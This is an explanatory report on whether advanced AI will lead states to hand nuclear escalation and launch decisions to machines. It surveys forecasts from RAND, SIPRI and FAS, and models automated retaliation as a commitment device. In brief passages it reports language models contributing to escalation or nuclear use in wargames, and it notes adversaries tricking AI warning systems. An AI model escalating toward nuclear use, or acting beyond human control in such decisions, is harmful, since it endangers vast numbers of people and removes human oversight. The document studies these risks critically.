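# Will advanced AI push states to let machines make escalation decisions?

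## What does it mean to delegate an escalation decision to a machine?

An escalation decision is a choice to raise a conflict to a more violent or dangerous level, such as deciding to sink a warship after weeks of threats or to fire a nuclear weapon, whether first or in reply. A state delegates such a decision to a machine when it arranges for a system's output, rather than a new human choice, to determine whether the escalatory act takes place.

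Strategists have debated arrangements of this kind since the 1950s. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the debate, since software now does some of the monitoring, sorting and planning that staff officers used to do. Whether states will also delegate the escalation decision itself depends at least as much on what they would gain as on what the technology can do. Most of the possible gains make sense only in the context of nuclear strategy.

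### Some nuclear strategy

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable losses in return. Cortino and Murphy, in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, write that American deterrence depends on a credible guarantee that the country's nuclear forces can strike in any circumstances. Credibility is how strongly the target of a threat believes that the other side will carry it out, and different audiences need different amounts of it. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, quote the British defence minister Denis Healey, who reckoned that five per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five per cent.

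A threat to retaliate also depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States, Russia and China put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some will survive, because an attacker has trouble finding them. But surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. An attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could give that order is called decapitation. Launch on warning is one way to address both dangers. It means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. This lets leaders act before they or their missiles are destroyed, but it relies entirely on the sensors being right.

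Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people and systems through which a state orders or prevents nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the United States' NC3 comprises 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes the task of NC3 as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always be ready to fire on a proper order and never fire without one. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that meeting both demands is effectively impossible.

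Countries differ in who can authorise nuclear use. In the United States, only the President can. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the President would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and others after a warning of attack. Military advisers can give advice, but they must then transmit whatever order the President gives. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how India and Pakistan instead have collective bodies under their prime ministers.

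The last term is crisis stability, which means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. It weakens when governments fear losing their weapons or leaders to a first strike, because waiting then looks riskier than acting.

### Four degrees of delegation

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American intercontinental missiles and gave the report its highest confidence rating. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" in front of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch. According to Horowitz and colleagues, he put the odds of a real attack at about even, but told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellite had in fact detected sunlight on clouds. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer 2025) explains that Petrov thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five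 missiles, and that he distrusted the warning system because it was new and little tested.

Suppose the same report arrives during a tense crisis, in a country that can set up its forces however it likes. The machine could have one of four broad roles: sensing, advising, acting unless a human stops it, or acting with no human able to stop it.

A machine that only senses turns a heat signature into an alert and sends it to a command centre. People then work out what the five tracks mean and what to do about them. Saltini and colleagues explain that in American practice an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, so a satellite's report of five missiles would need confirmation from, say, a ground radar. Design choices still matter in this limited role. Petrov's screen showed a missile strike, although the satellite had measured only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues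 suggest that a screen reporting the flash would have put less pressure on his judgement, but would have left a person in a hurry with one more step of interpretation.

A decision support system is software that informs or advises a human decision-maker but does not itself act. It would calculate where and when the five missiles will land, compare their tracks with intelligence files to assess whether the alarm is false, and list possible responses. The United States already uses software for much of this, and Saltini and colleagues stress that none of this software makes launch decisions. A leader who uses such a system has therefore not formally delegated the decision.

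A leader who keeps the final say may still, in practice, have delegated much of the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can turn advice into a decision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on firing, and Army investigators concluded that they had trusted their radar system too readily. Horowitz and colleagues discuss this case and also describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that had no authority to fire. It was meant to tell the leadership when it would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply it with data that matched what the leadership already feared, and the program's assessments then strengthened the fear.

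A state could also let the machine act unless a human stops it. Software classifies the five tracks as an attack and starts a launch sequence, which a designated person can cancel. This power to stop or reverse a machine's action is called a human override. The big difference from a machine that only advises is that inaction now leads to a nuclear launch, even if the leader is asleep, dead or undecided. The override also depends on having enough time and information, and Messmer warns of operators who have too little of either to challenge a machine's error. An officer like Petrov would be a real safeguard if he had an hour to decide whether to cancel, but I would not say the same if he had ninety seconds and a screen full of high probabilities of an attack.

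Once someone switches on a system with no override, it launches whenever it detects an attack. Herman Kahn, an American strategist, described such computers in the late 1950s and called them doomsday machines. Geist and Lohn note that he offered them as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy. In the five-missile case, the system's response depends entirely on rules written beforehand. A programmer might have told it to ignore a salvo as small as five, but only if they had thought of it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the experts who write such rules may not know what the signs of a real pre-emptive attack would be. Machine learning can't learn those signs either, because no pre-emptive nuclear attack has ever happened to supply the data.

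Military writers often use a different vocabulary for the same scale. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an article in War on the Rocks, defines a human as "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for human input, "on the loop" when a person monitors it and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when nobody can. Sensing and advising both keep the human in the loop. The article also notes that autonomy in this sense describes a machine's relationship to a human, not its intelligence. A seismometer wired to a launch circuit would be complete delegation with no intelligence, while a brilliant AI adviser might leave every decision with the President. The claim that better AI will lead states to delegate more therefore needs its own argument.

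### Officers, torpedoes and drones

Automated launch is the use of a system that, once switched on, can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision, whether or not it has a cancel button. People sometimes confuse it with pre-delegation, which gives subordinate human officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as when they lose contact with the capital.

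Both arrangements help ensure that retaliation happens when the leadership wants it, so Saltini and colleagues list both as "positive controls". But an officer can question a warning that shows only five missiles. The officer can also panic or disobey, which is presumably why some governments would rather not rely on officers. The Soviet Perimeter system, which by most accounts used sensors to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, falls somewhere between the two arrangements.

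Launching a weapon that steers itself does not delegate the escalation decision, because a person has already chosen the attack. Every intercontinental ballistic missile, for example, navigates by its own instruments after launch. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo also known as Status-6, may have software that helps it evade defences, but in 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could select its own target.

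An uncrewed bomber on patrol with nuclear weapons aboard is a harder case, because it takes off before anyone has decided to attack. Horowitz and colleagues argue that its owners would have effectively delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to some mixture of radio links and onboard automation. That seems too strong for an aircraft that releases nothing without a coded order from home, but it fits one whose software may fire when the radio link fails. Delegation depends on whether a person chose the particular attack before the machine began operating without human control.

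### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about delegation tend to run three claims together:

1. The pressure on states to delegate escalation decisions is growing.
2. States yield to that pressure.
3. Yielding makes war more likely.

Any of these can be true while the next one is false.

The pressure to delegate depends on what a government would gain by delegating, or thinks it would gain. Evidence of this pressure would include shorter warning times, better methods of finding submarines and mobile launchers, and experiments in which people find an automated threat more believable than a human one. Horowitz and colleagues expect the pressure to be greatest on states that doubt their second-strike capability. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some analysts already urge governments to delegate nuclear decisions to automated systems, but this is weak evidence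 that governments themselves feel pressure to do so.

Evidence of whether states yield to the pressure to delegate comes from what they build, fund, deploy and write into doctrine, and from what their leaders do in exercises. States may respond to that pressure without delegating. Participants at a February 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop observed that governments can gain decision time in several ways, and that some of these may carry less risk than AI. Leaders may also refuse to delegate. Geist and Lohn report that neither American nor Soviet officials were inclined to entrust launch decisions to computers, partly because they guarded that power jealously. Four of the five major nuclear powers have since agreed to political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions, though the workshop found no shared understanding of what that requires. Secrecy makes all of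 this evidence patchy, and software, unlike missile silos, cannot be observed by satellite.

The claim about war is the hardest to test. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war in history, nuclear or otherwise, so the evidence has to come from false alarms, failures of automated systems in other fields, and wargames and simulations. Even the direction of the effect is open to dispute, since delegation could reduce the risk of war in calm periods and greatly increase it in a crisis. Geist and Lohn distinguish crisis stability from first-strike stability, which exists when no state can attack out of the blue without serious fear of devastating retaliation. Overwhelming automatic retaliation is the best deterrent to such an attack, but Geist and Lohn call it "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when governments are moving nuclear forces to send signals and mistakes are more likely.

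The danger could also grow without any state handing escalation decisions to machines. The Federation of American Scientists warns that governments may assume the worst and believe that a rival has connected automated launch to its early warning system. A government that believes this may act on it, even if it is wrong.

A government might delegate for two main reasons, credibility and speed. It may fear that its enemy expects its leader to back down, and so want automatic retaliation as a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises the option of backing down later. Or it may fear that a missile warning will leave its leader too little time to decide. Credibility requires the enemy to know about the system and believe that nobody will switch it off, but a government that only wants speed can keep the system secret and give the leader a way to cancel the response, provided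 the leader can use it in time.

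## What have analysts forecast since RAND's 2018 study?

In May and June 2017, Geist and Lohn ran three workshops for RAND on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Their 2018 study makes several predictions about how much of an escalation decision people will leave to machines. Other analysts have since made their own, and enough time has passed to check some of these predictions.

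### The RAND workshops

The first workshop, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The organisers thought world politics was easier to predict than AI, so they started from four imagined conflicts and asked which uses of AI would appeal to the states involved. In one, the New START treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons collapses and Russia gains a large lead. In another, China reaches parity with both countries. In the third, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. In the fourth, a collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at its neighbours. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a future standoff less stable, though they also supposed every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart.

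Nineteen people came to the second workshop, in San Francisco. Seven said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They disagreed considerably about whether AI should advise leaders on nuclear matters in a crisis. Some wanted such tasks to stay strictly under human control, and others replied that this was unrealistic.

The third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, had 15 participants, including people from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. They discussed how to address the problems the earlier groups had raised. One subgroup suggested, as a provocation, that an AI system could one day serve as the arms control regime itself, ruling on violations without human input.

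Geist and Lohn sorted expectations about AI into four futures. In the first, superintelligent machines far outmatch people and either save humanity or destroy it, which makes nuclear strategy a side issue. In the second, a "limited breakout", AI leaps ahead suddenly but remains worse than humans at some things. In the third, AI reaches much the same level through continuous incremental progress. In the fourth, AI reaches a plateau once current techniques mature. The study focuses on the second and third futures, in which AI is very capable but still makes mistakes.

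The participants also fell into three camps, which disagreed about what such an AI would mean for nuclear security:

- Complacents thought the relevant problems too hard for AI to change much, even by 2040. In their view, judging when to escalate is such a broad task that any computer better than humans at it would have to be better than humans in general.
- Alarmists feared that AI would upset the nuclear balance, and some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. A few had worked on earlier attempts to write such algorithms and had come away uneasy about how inept they were.
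- Subversionists concentrated on an enemy's ability to trick an AI system. This could be dangerous if the system was supposed to detect an attack, but reassuring if it was supposed to hunt for the enemy's missiles.

These camps disagree about what AI can do and how it might fail. How willing governments are to delegate decisions to it is a separate question. An Alarmist could expect states to delegate recklessly, while a Complacent could expect them never to see a reason to delegate.

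### What RAND predicted about delegation

Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that anyone would build autonomous control directly into "any of the domestic launchers or command-and-control platforms". But they also wrote that AI would almost certainly become more prominent in decisions leading up to war, in escalation decisions "and even launch decisions".

The two are consistent if the AI advises and a human follows its advice too readily. Geist and Lohn were therefore predicting that people would leave decisions to AI in practice, more than that states would design systems to make decisions without them.

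In the first prediction, "domestic" means American, so it does not cover Russia, Pakistan or North Korea. Geist and Lohn give no reason for this prediction where they make it. The closest they come is in their history of the Cold War, where they write that automating retaliation was not a logical answer to problems such as crisis stability or forcing an enemy to act. The second prediction, that AI will gain its prominence "eventually or gradually", has no date, so it would be hard to prove wrong in any particular year.

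Geist and Lohn were more specific about how leaders might come to trust an AI adviser. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat the world champion at the board game Go, and its developers were moving on to the computer game StarCraft, which involves logistics and a much wider range of moves. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI system could play at least some stages of military wargames better than any human. Once people had seen that, commanders would probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. Geist and Lohn acknowledged that the step from wargames to war is the weak point in this argument. They worried that people who rely on AI to plan a route or answer email would carry that confidence into a nuclear crisis, where it might be unwarranted.

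Some participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Geist and Lohn noticed that the difference seemed to be generational, though they called this observation anecdotal. They suggested that whoever is in charge by 2040 will be more comfortable giving up some control.

Participants agreed more firmly about timing. They expected the greatest risk just after AI gains a new capability, such as advising on escalation, because users will not yet know how the system fails. They expected errors to become rarer as the technology improves and people learn its limits, until the system makes fewer mistakes than the humans it replaces and has a stabilising effect.

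In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, an article for a wider audience, Lohn and Geist (2018) described AI that could guide decisions about escalation or launch as "off in the distance for now", but said there was a real chance it would eventually arrive. They also argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon, for instance by making governments fear for the missiles and submarines they rely on to retaliate.

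### Later forecasts

Horowitz and colleagues, writing a year later, expected more restraint. They predicted that most nuclear-armed states would probably not automate early warning or command and control any further, because the Petrov incident had taught them about automation bias, except that states might combine humans and machines more closely to catch false alarms, and a state worried about its second-strike capability might still automate, believing this would strengthen deterrence. They thought it possible, though less likely, that a risk-tolerant government would automate in the hope of managing escalation better.

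These exceptions are broad. Catching false alarms is the obvious reason to put AI into an early warning system, so a government could automate a good deal and still fall under the first exception. On the second, Geist and Lohn report that Russia and China both appear to think the United States is trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues add that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China is investing heavily in AI decision support partly for this reason. If both governments qualify as insecure, the forecast of restraint does not apply to two of the three largest nuclear powers.

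The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gathered views from a wider set of countries through workshops in cities including Beijing, Colombo and Seoul. In the project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) considered it beyond dispute that advances in AI would affect nuclear forces, but left open when, how and in which countries. They expected adoption to be "slow and steady", since armed forces usually take up new technology that way. They also found it hard to imagine AI alone being the deciding trigger for nuclear use, and gave at least equal weight to political tension, poor communication and badly signalled intentions.

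Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers for *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021). They concluded that emerging technologies weaken nuclear deterrence by raising nuclear risk, but also open up opportunities for disarmament. This finding is of little help in predicting whether states will let machines make escalation decisions.

By 2025 analysts were paying more attention to delegation that happens without anyone clearly deciding on it. The 30 people at a Federation of American Scientists workshop that February broadly expected AI to spread gradually into military and even nuclear activities. In a background paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson wrote that as ordinary computing comes to depend on AI, AI may become part of core nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems by default. The Federation's *Artificial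 Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a second event a year later, where more than 60 participants placed possible uses of AI in directing nuclear forces along a spectrum, with fully automated launch authority at the extreme end. The Federation then recommended "firebreaks" against function creep, in which agencies introduce a tool for support work and gradually use it for more sensitive decisions without a new review.

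Suppose a navy buys software to predict when its missiles will need maintenance. Its predictions are the best guide to which missiles are ready, so planners let it recommend which ones to assign to which targets. Later someone connects it to the warning system so that its recommendations are up to date when an alert comes in. Each step saves time and looks harmless, and nobody ever proposes delegating an escalation decision. This route to delegation doesn't require leaders to fear a decapitation strike or want to look resolute, so it is quite different from the one Horowitz and colleagues had in mind.

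Rivalry is the main driver in SIPRI's more recent forecast. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, argue that the prospect of strategic advantage could keep states inclined to integrate AI more deeply, even while they discuss human control. Fear of being left behind may then push a state to add more automation to its nuclear forces. It may also lead the state to build different kinds of weapons or adopt launch on warning, neither of which requires delegation to a machine. Geist and Lohn described something similar in Russia in 2018. Russia was reinvesting in large missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to target, and so was moving towards launching during an American attack instead of waiting it out.

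Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin are among the analysts who recommend automation instead of forecasting it. In 2019 they argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in *Out of the Loop Again*, 2025). They made the case again in 2024, writing in their title that America needed a "dead hand" more than ever, which suggests that the United States had not built one by then.

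### How the forecasts look in October 2026

Geist and Lohn called continuous incremental progress in AI arguably the most plausible reading of the trends, and that has held up reasonably well. Progress has not plateaued and superintelligence has not arrived, so AI is in the middle range they thought most relevant.

They did not foresee, though, that much of the current debate would be about general-purpose language models. Their examples of machine strategy were programs that play games. The Complacents were reassured because they thought judging escalation would require general ability, which then seemed remote. By early 2025, Wolfsthal and Stephenson could cite models that solve advanced mathematical problems and complex programming tasks, and models have improved a great deal since. General ability may still fall well short of what a nuclear crisis demands, but it no longer seems remote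 enough to justify the Complacents' confidence.

Researchers have also put language models into wargames, and Su and colleagues cite several studies in which the models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. Taking part in a wargame doesn't show that a model can play it better than any human, so the prediction for 2040 remains open.

RAND may turn out to be right that AI will gain prominence in escalation and launch decisions, but so far there is more evidence of its use in warning and data processing. In RAND's favour, participants at both Federation events said that parts of NC3 already use AI, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026 to speed up military adoption. But participants at the 2025 workshop described the AI now in use mostly as the older, rule-based kind, which combines data from several command centres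 for early warning. Nuclear forces have used such programs for decades, according to Horowitz and colleagues, so their presence does not show that AI's role has grown since 2018. Public reporting does not make clear whether NC3 includes any generative AI, and both Federation reports treat AI advice on a launch decision as a possibility.

RAND's prediction about American launchers is consistent with all public information. RAND deserves only modest credit for this, because a forecast that something will not happen by 2040 looks correct every year until it fails. Information that remains secret could also contradict the prediction.

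"Slow and steady" fairly describes the American case up to 2025. Participants with government experience told the Federation of American Scientists that much of the existing equipment is too outdated to run AI, and that people who work on NC3 do not like taking risks. Both obstacles could weaken. Old hardware may have kept AI out as much as good judgement did, and that hardware is about to change. The United States expects to spend nearly a trillion dollars over a decade on its nuclear forces, and new command systems are a major part of the plan.

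Some of the forecasts, including the generational split, cannot be scored yet. At the 2025 workshop, some participants guessed that national leaders, being older, would be slower to trust AI. Others disagreed, saying that leaders often accept AI more readily than the people working under them. If the second group is right, seniority matters as well as age, and someone who was a young sceptic in 2017 might become more trusting on reaching high office. Trust can also disappear quickly. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw both an algorithm and a human make mistakes lost confidence in the algorithm faster. Testing RAND's observation properly would require questioning the same officials repeatedly over many years.

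The claim about the riskiest period also assumes that a capability arrives once and then matures, but developers now replace their models every few months, and each replacement can fail in new ways. Participants at the 2026 event described AI models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, and warned that testing lags behind the search for new uses. If armed forces kept up with the newest models, the dangerous early period might never end. Slow nuclear procurement would help, since a system that stays in service for twenty years gives its users time to learn its faults.

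There is also no way to check whether SIPRI is right to doubt that AI alone could trigger nuclear use. No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but that is consistent with the doubt being either justified or badly mistaken.

### How much is workshop opinion worth?

Analysts have forecast less than the number of reports suggests. The three RAND workshops filled 50 places in total, and Geist and Lohn give no votes or probabilities, only saying that participants agreed or "seemed to agree". A reader cannot tell whether "unlikely" means one chance in three or one in a hundred. Onderco and Zutt's survey has the advantage of collecting answers from individuals, which gives a confident speaker less chance to influence the others.

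The forecasts also depend on who was invited. Geist and Lohn admit that their AI experts were probably more interested in safety than most people in the field, so the Complacent view may have been more common in the field than among their participants. The Federation held both of its events with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI and paid for the events. This probably affected who came and what they talked about, though it does not make the participants wrong. The forecasts are also not fully independent. Horowitz and colleagues cite the RAND study, and SIPRI's 2025 report builds on its 2020 one, so agreement among several forecasts may represent two or three independent opinions instead of six.

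At least one prediction from the 2017 workshops, outside nuclear strategy, can be tested against later events. Several AI researchers at the San Francisco workshop argued that computing hardware might become the bottleneck for AI, and that the small number of factories making the chips might allow some control over it. Many other participants were sceptical. The Federation of American Scientists observes that the United States has since made a concentrated effort to restrict exports of the equipment behind advanced AI. The minority had identified the part of AI that governments would try to control, though export restrictions are not an arms control regime and so don't prove the sceptics wrong.

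Workshops are better for identifying mechanisms and obstacles than for estimating probabilities. A participant with government experience can give something close to testimony that a command system is too old to run AI, but can only make an educated guess about what a President will accept in 2040. Guesses about other countries are weaker still, because a meeting in California or Washington can reveal little about how officials in Islamabad or Pyongyang would weigh the choice to automate. SIPRI's regional workshops came closer, but Boulanin and colleagues still found little detail in official sources about how nuclear-armed states intend to use AI in their forces.

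## Why could removing the human make a threat more credible?

The idea behind using automatic retaliation as a commitment device is that a threat is more believable if the leader can no longer back down. This idea is much older than the forecasts about AI and doesn't depend on them.

### From burnt bridges to the doomsday machine

The American economist Thomas Schelling did more than anyone to work this out. He summed up his idea in the sentence "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school, when he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory (the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices).

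Schelling (1980) gives the full argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which first appeared in 1960. Some threats only tell the enemy what the threatener would want to do anyway, such as fighting back against an invader. Others are threats to do something that would hurt both sides, and that the threatener would have no reason to do once the moment arrived. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can reply in kind is usually like this. The argument then runs as follows:

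1. A state threatens a nuclear attack if its enemy crosses a certain line.
2. If the enemy crosses it anyway, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out would only bring ruin on both countries.
3. A rational leader who still has a choice will therefore hold back.
4. The enemy can see this in advance, so it doubts the threat and may cross the line.
5. If the leader had no choice left, and the enemy knew it, the enemy would lose this reason for doubt.

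So a leader may gain by giving up beforehand the choice of whether to carry out a threat. The downside looks small, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Schelling compares the leader to a driver who is going too fast to stop. Once the other driver realises that only he can prevent the crash, he has to give way.

*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, gives many examples of commitments that rely on people and need no computer. A general burns the bridge behind his own army. The United States kept a few thousand soldiers in West Berlin who could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but whose deaths would have made it almost impossible for Washington to stay out of the war. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers that if the country came under attack, they should treat any government order to stop resisting as false.

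But people, including Norwegian officers, can still change their minds. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that even when a state puts its forces on high alert or gives launch authority to junior commanders, somebody must still decide to launch. A computer will launch no matter how ruinous the result, unless its programmers have told it to take the result into account.

Herman Kahn's doomsday machine is an extreme example of removing the human. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine excerpt from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes a device that can destroy all human life. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country. Coding errors aside, Kahn thought this would seem the ideal way to deter a direct attack, since a Soviet leader who ordered one would be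 killing himself and his entire population.

Kahn then imagined a version for lesser offences. The United States would give the computer everything it needed to follow world affairs, publish a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union, and announce that any violation would end the world. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, and both governments to race to publish first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

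Kahn did not want anyone to build either device. A paper from the Hudson Institute lists the six qualities he looked for in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine clearly has the first three, but Kahn thought it far too hard to control. Any deterrent might fail, and the failure of this one would kill too many people too automatically. He had once been wary of discussing it, in case some colonel drew up an official requirement for one, but he was surprised to find that everybody considered it unacceptable. He believed that most decision-makers would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or give way to the enemy almost to the point of surrender, than build one. These were only Kahn's impressions, but they suggest that people can understand the argument for automation and still not want to automate.

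### What the target has to believe

A threat can work even if the target thinks it probably won't be carried out. Suppose a country is considering whether to invade a small neighbour that a nuclear-armed state has promised to defend. To the invader, a successful invasion is worth 10, nuclear punishment is worth −100, and not invading is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of punishment, the invader expects to gain 10 × (1 − *p*) and to lose 100 × *p*. The gain is larger, so it invades, whenever *p* is below 10/110, or about 9%.

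Schelling's general formula for this threshold is 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the loss from punishment divided by the gain from crossing the line. Here *X* is 10. Denis Healey's remark that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians fits the formula if the Russians stood to lose at least 19 times what they could gain.

Suppose a human leader controls the response, and the invader puts the chance of retaliation at 5%. The invader's expected gain is 9.5 and its expected loss is 5, so it invades. The defender could instead build a machine with a 90% chance of firing after an invasion, allowing for broken sensors and other faults. If the invader were sure that this machine existed, it would not invade.

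The invader doesn't need to be sure that the machine exists, though. Let *q* be the invader's estimate of the probability that it does. If there is no machine, the invader still faces a 5% chance that a human will retaliate. The overall chance of punishment is then 0.9*q* + 0.05 × (1 − *q*), which passes the 9% threshold when *q* reaches about 4.8%. A one-in-twenty chance in the invader's estimate is therefore enough to prevent the invasion. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that a reasonable chance that the system is real might be enough to make a government consider backing down.

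The figure is low partly because the risk of retaliation by a human leader was already more than half of what was needed to deter the invader. If the invader thought that a human leader would never retaliate, it would have to see about a 10% chance that the machine existed before it stayed at home. The value of the prize matters even more. If the territory were worth 50 instead of 10, the invader would accept any risk of punishment below a third, and would have to think the machine at least one-third likely to exist before it was deterred. A machine that nobody can verify may therefore discourage an opportunist but do little against a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

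The argument also applies much more to some threats than to others. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nobody doubts a country will defend its own territory, but that threats to defend someone else's are hard to believe. If an enemy already thinks there is a 60% chance that a leader would answer a nuclear attack on the capital, it has no reason to attack at these payoffs, and a machine would add nothing to deterrence. A government might still automate its response to such an attack because it fears decapitation, but that reason is separate from credibility. The credibility argument applies best to a state protecting an ally, or to an aggressor that wants to frighten others away from a country it has invaded.

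### What the committer has to risk

Automation benefits the state that builds the machine only if the fall in the chance of a challenge, multiplied by the loss from a challenge, is greater than the added chance of war multiplied by the loss from war. Suppose the machine reduces the chance of a challenge by 60 percentage points, losing the disputed territory counts as a loss of 10, and war counts as a further loss of 100. The benefit is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the added chance of war has to stay below 6%. If war counts as a further loss of 1,000, the limit falls to 0.6%.

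The machine could start a war by working properly as well as by malfunctioning. Suppose the chance of a challenge is 70% under human control and 10% with the machine. If a challenge leads to nuclear war one time in twenty under human control and nine times in ten with the machine, the overall chance of war rises from 3.5% to 9%, even though challenges are much rarer. If the machine's owner would accept an increase of up to 6 percentage points in exchange for fewer challenges, this 5.5-point increase leaves half a point for false alarms before the machine does its owner more harm than good. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of firing by mistake would use up that half-point in five years.

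Schelling writes that a challenge might still happen if the threatener has misjudged what the enemy wants or failed to communicate the threat, or if the enemy committed itself to going ahead before learning of it. A human leader who discovered such a mistake could decide not to carry out the threat. Schelling makes a similar reservation in *The Art of Commitment*, where he writes that it would not be crazy for the United States to arrange things so that it had to carry out its threats, provided it could be sure that the Soviets understood the consequences and could control themselves.

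A loss of 1,000 may be more realistic for an all-out nuclear war. The extra 5.5 points of risk would then be about nine times the limit, even with no false alarms. But if the invader would also lose 1,000, the chance of retaliation needed to deter it drops to about 1%, so the 5% chance that a human would retaliate is already enough. More destructive weapons can therefore make automation both more dangerous and less necessary. This assumes the leader is still 5% likely to retaliate when the consequences are ten times worse, which is doubtful.

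One way to reduce the risk would be to build a machine that is less likely to fire. If an invader were certain the machine existed, even a 10% chance of it firing would be enough to deter an invasion, and the chance that a failed threat leads to war would then be only 1%. This resembles what Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance, in which a state creates a risk of war that it cannot fully control instead of promising certain retaliation. However, with the payoffs above, the invader would have to be about 82% sure that such a machine existed to be deterred by it.

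### When both sides commit

In the discussion so far, only one side could build a machine. If both can, the result might resemble Kahn's race to publish criminal codes. Suppose two countries each want the other to give way in a dispute, and each can secretly install a system that will attack unless the other backs down. The table lists country A's result first and country B's second.

| | B holds back | B commits |
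|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **A commits** | +10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If A could commit first, in full view of B, B's best reply would be to hold back and lose 10. Collins shows the same thing in *Strategic moves and commitment* with the game of chicken, in which two people drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The game has two stable outcomes, and in each of them one driver goes straight while the other swerves. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver's best reply is to do so.

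Neither country has this advantage if it cannot see what the other has done. If *p* is the chance that the other country commits, a country that commits can expect 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, while one that holds back can expect −10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.1, so in the symmetric equilibrium, where both countries behave alike and neither can do better by changing its behaviour, each commits 10% of the time. Both commit, and go to war, 1% of the time.

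Each country loses 1 on average, whereas each would have had 0 if nobody could build such a machine. The 1% risk of war also accumulates, so after ten separate disputes of this kind, the chance of at least one war would be nearly 10%.

The danger does give both sides a reason for caution. Schelling wrote that the possibility of simultaneous commitment can itself discourage people from making commitments. If a collision cost 1,000 instead of 100, each country would commit only 1% of the time. But this calculation assumes that each government judges the other's intentions correctly, and the risk of war is much higher if both expect the other to back down. With the cost at 100, if each thought the other had only a 5% chance of committing, both would expect to gain by committing, and war would be certain.

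### Committing first and for good

For the commitment to work, the state has to make it before the enemy acts, make it irreversible and show it to the enemy, all of which are difficult.

Timing matters because a threat can deter only what the enemy has not yet done. Schelling advises anyone who expects a threat to do the forbidden thing, or at least become committed to it, before the threat arrives. A state that switches on its machine after enemy troops have crossed the border has to make them turn back, which Schelling considers harder than keeping them out. If the enemy cannot turn them back in time, the machine makes war certain.

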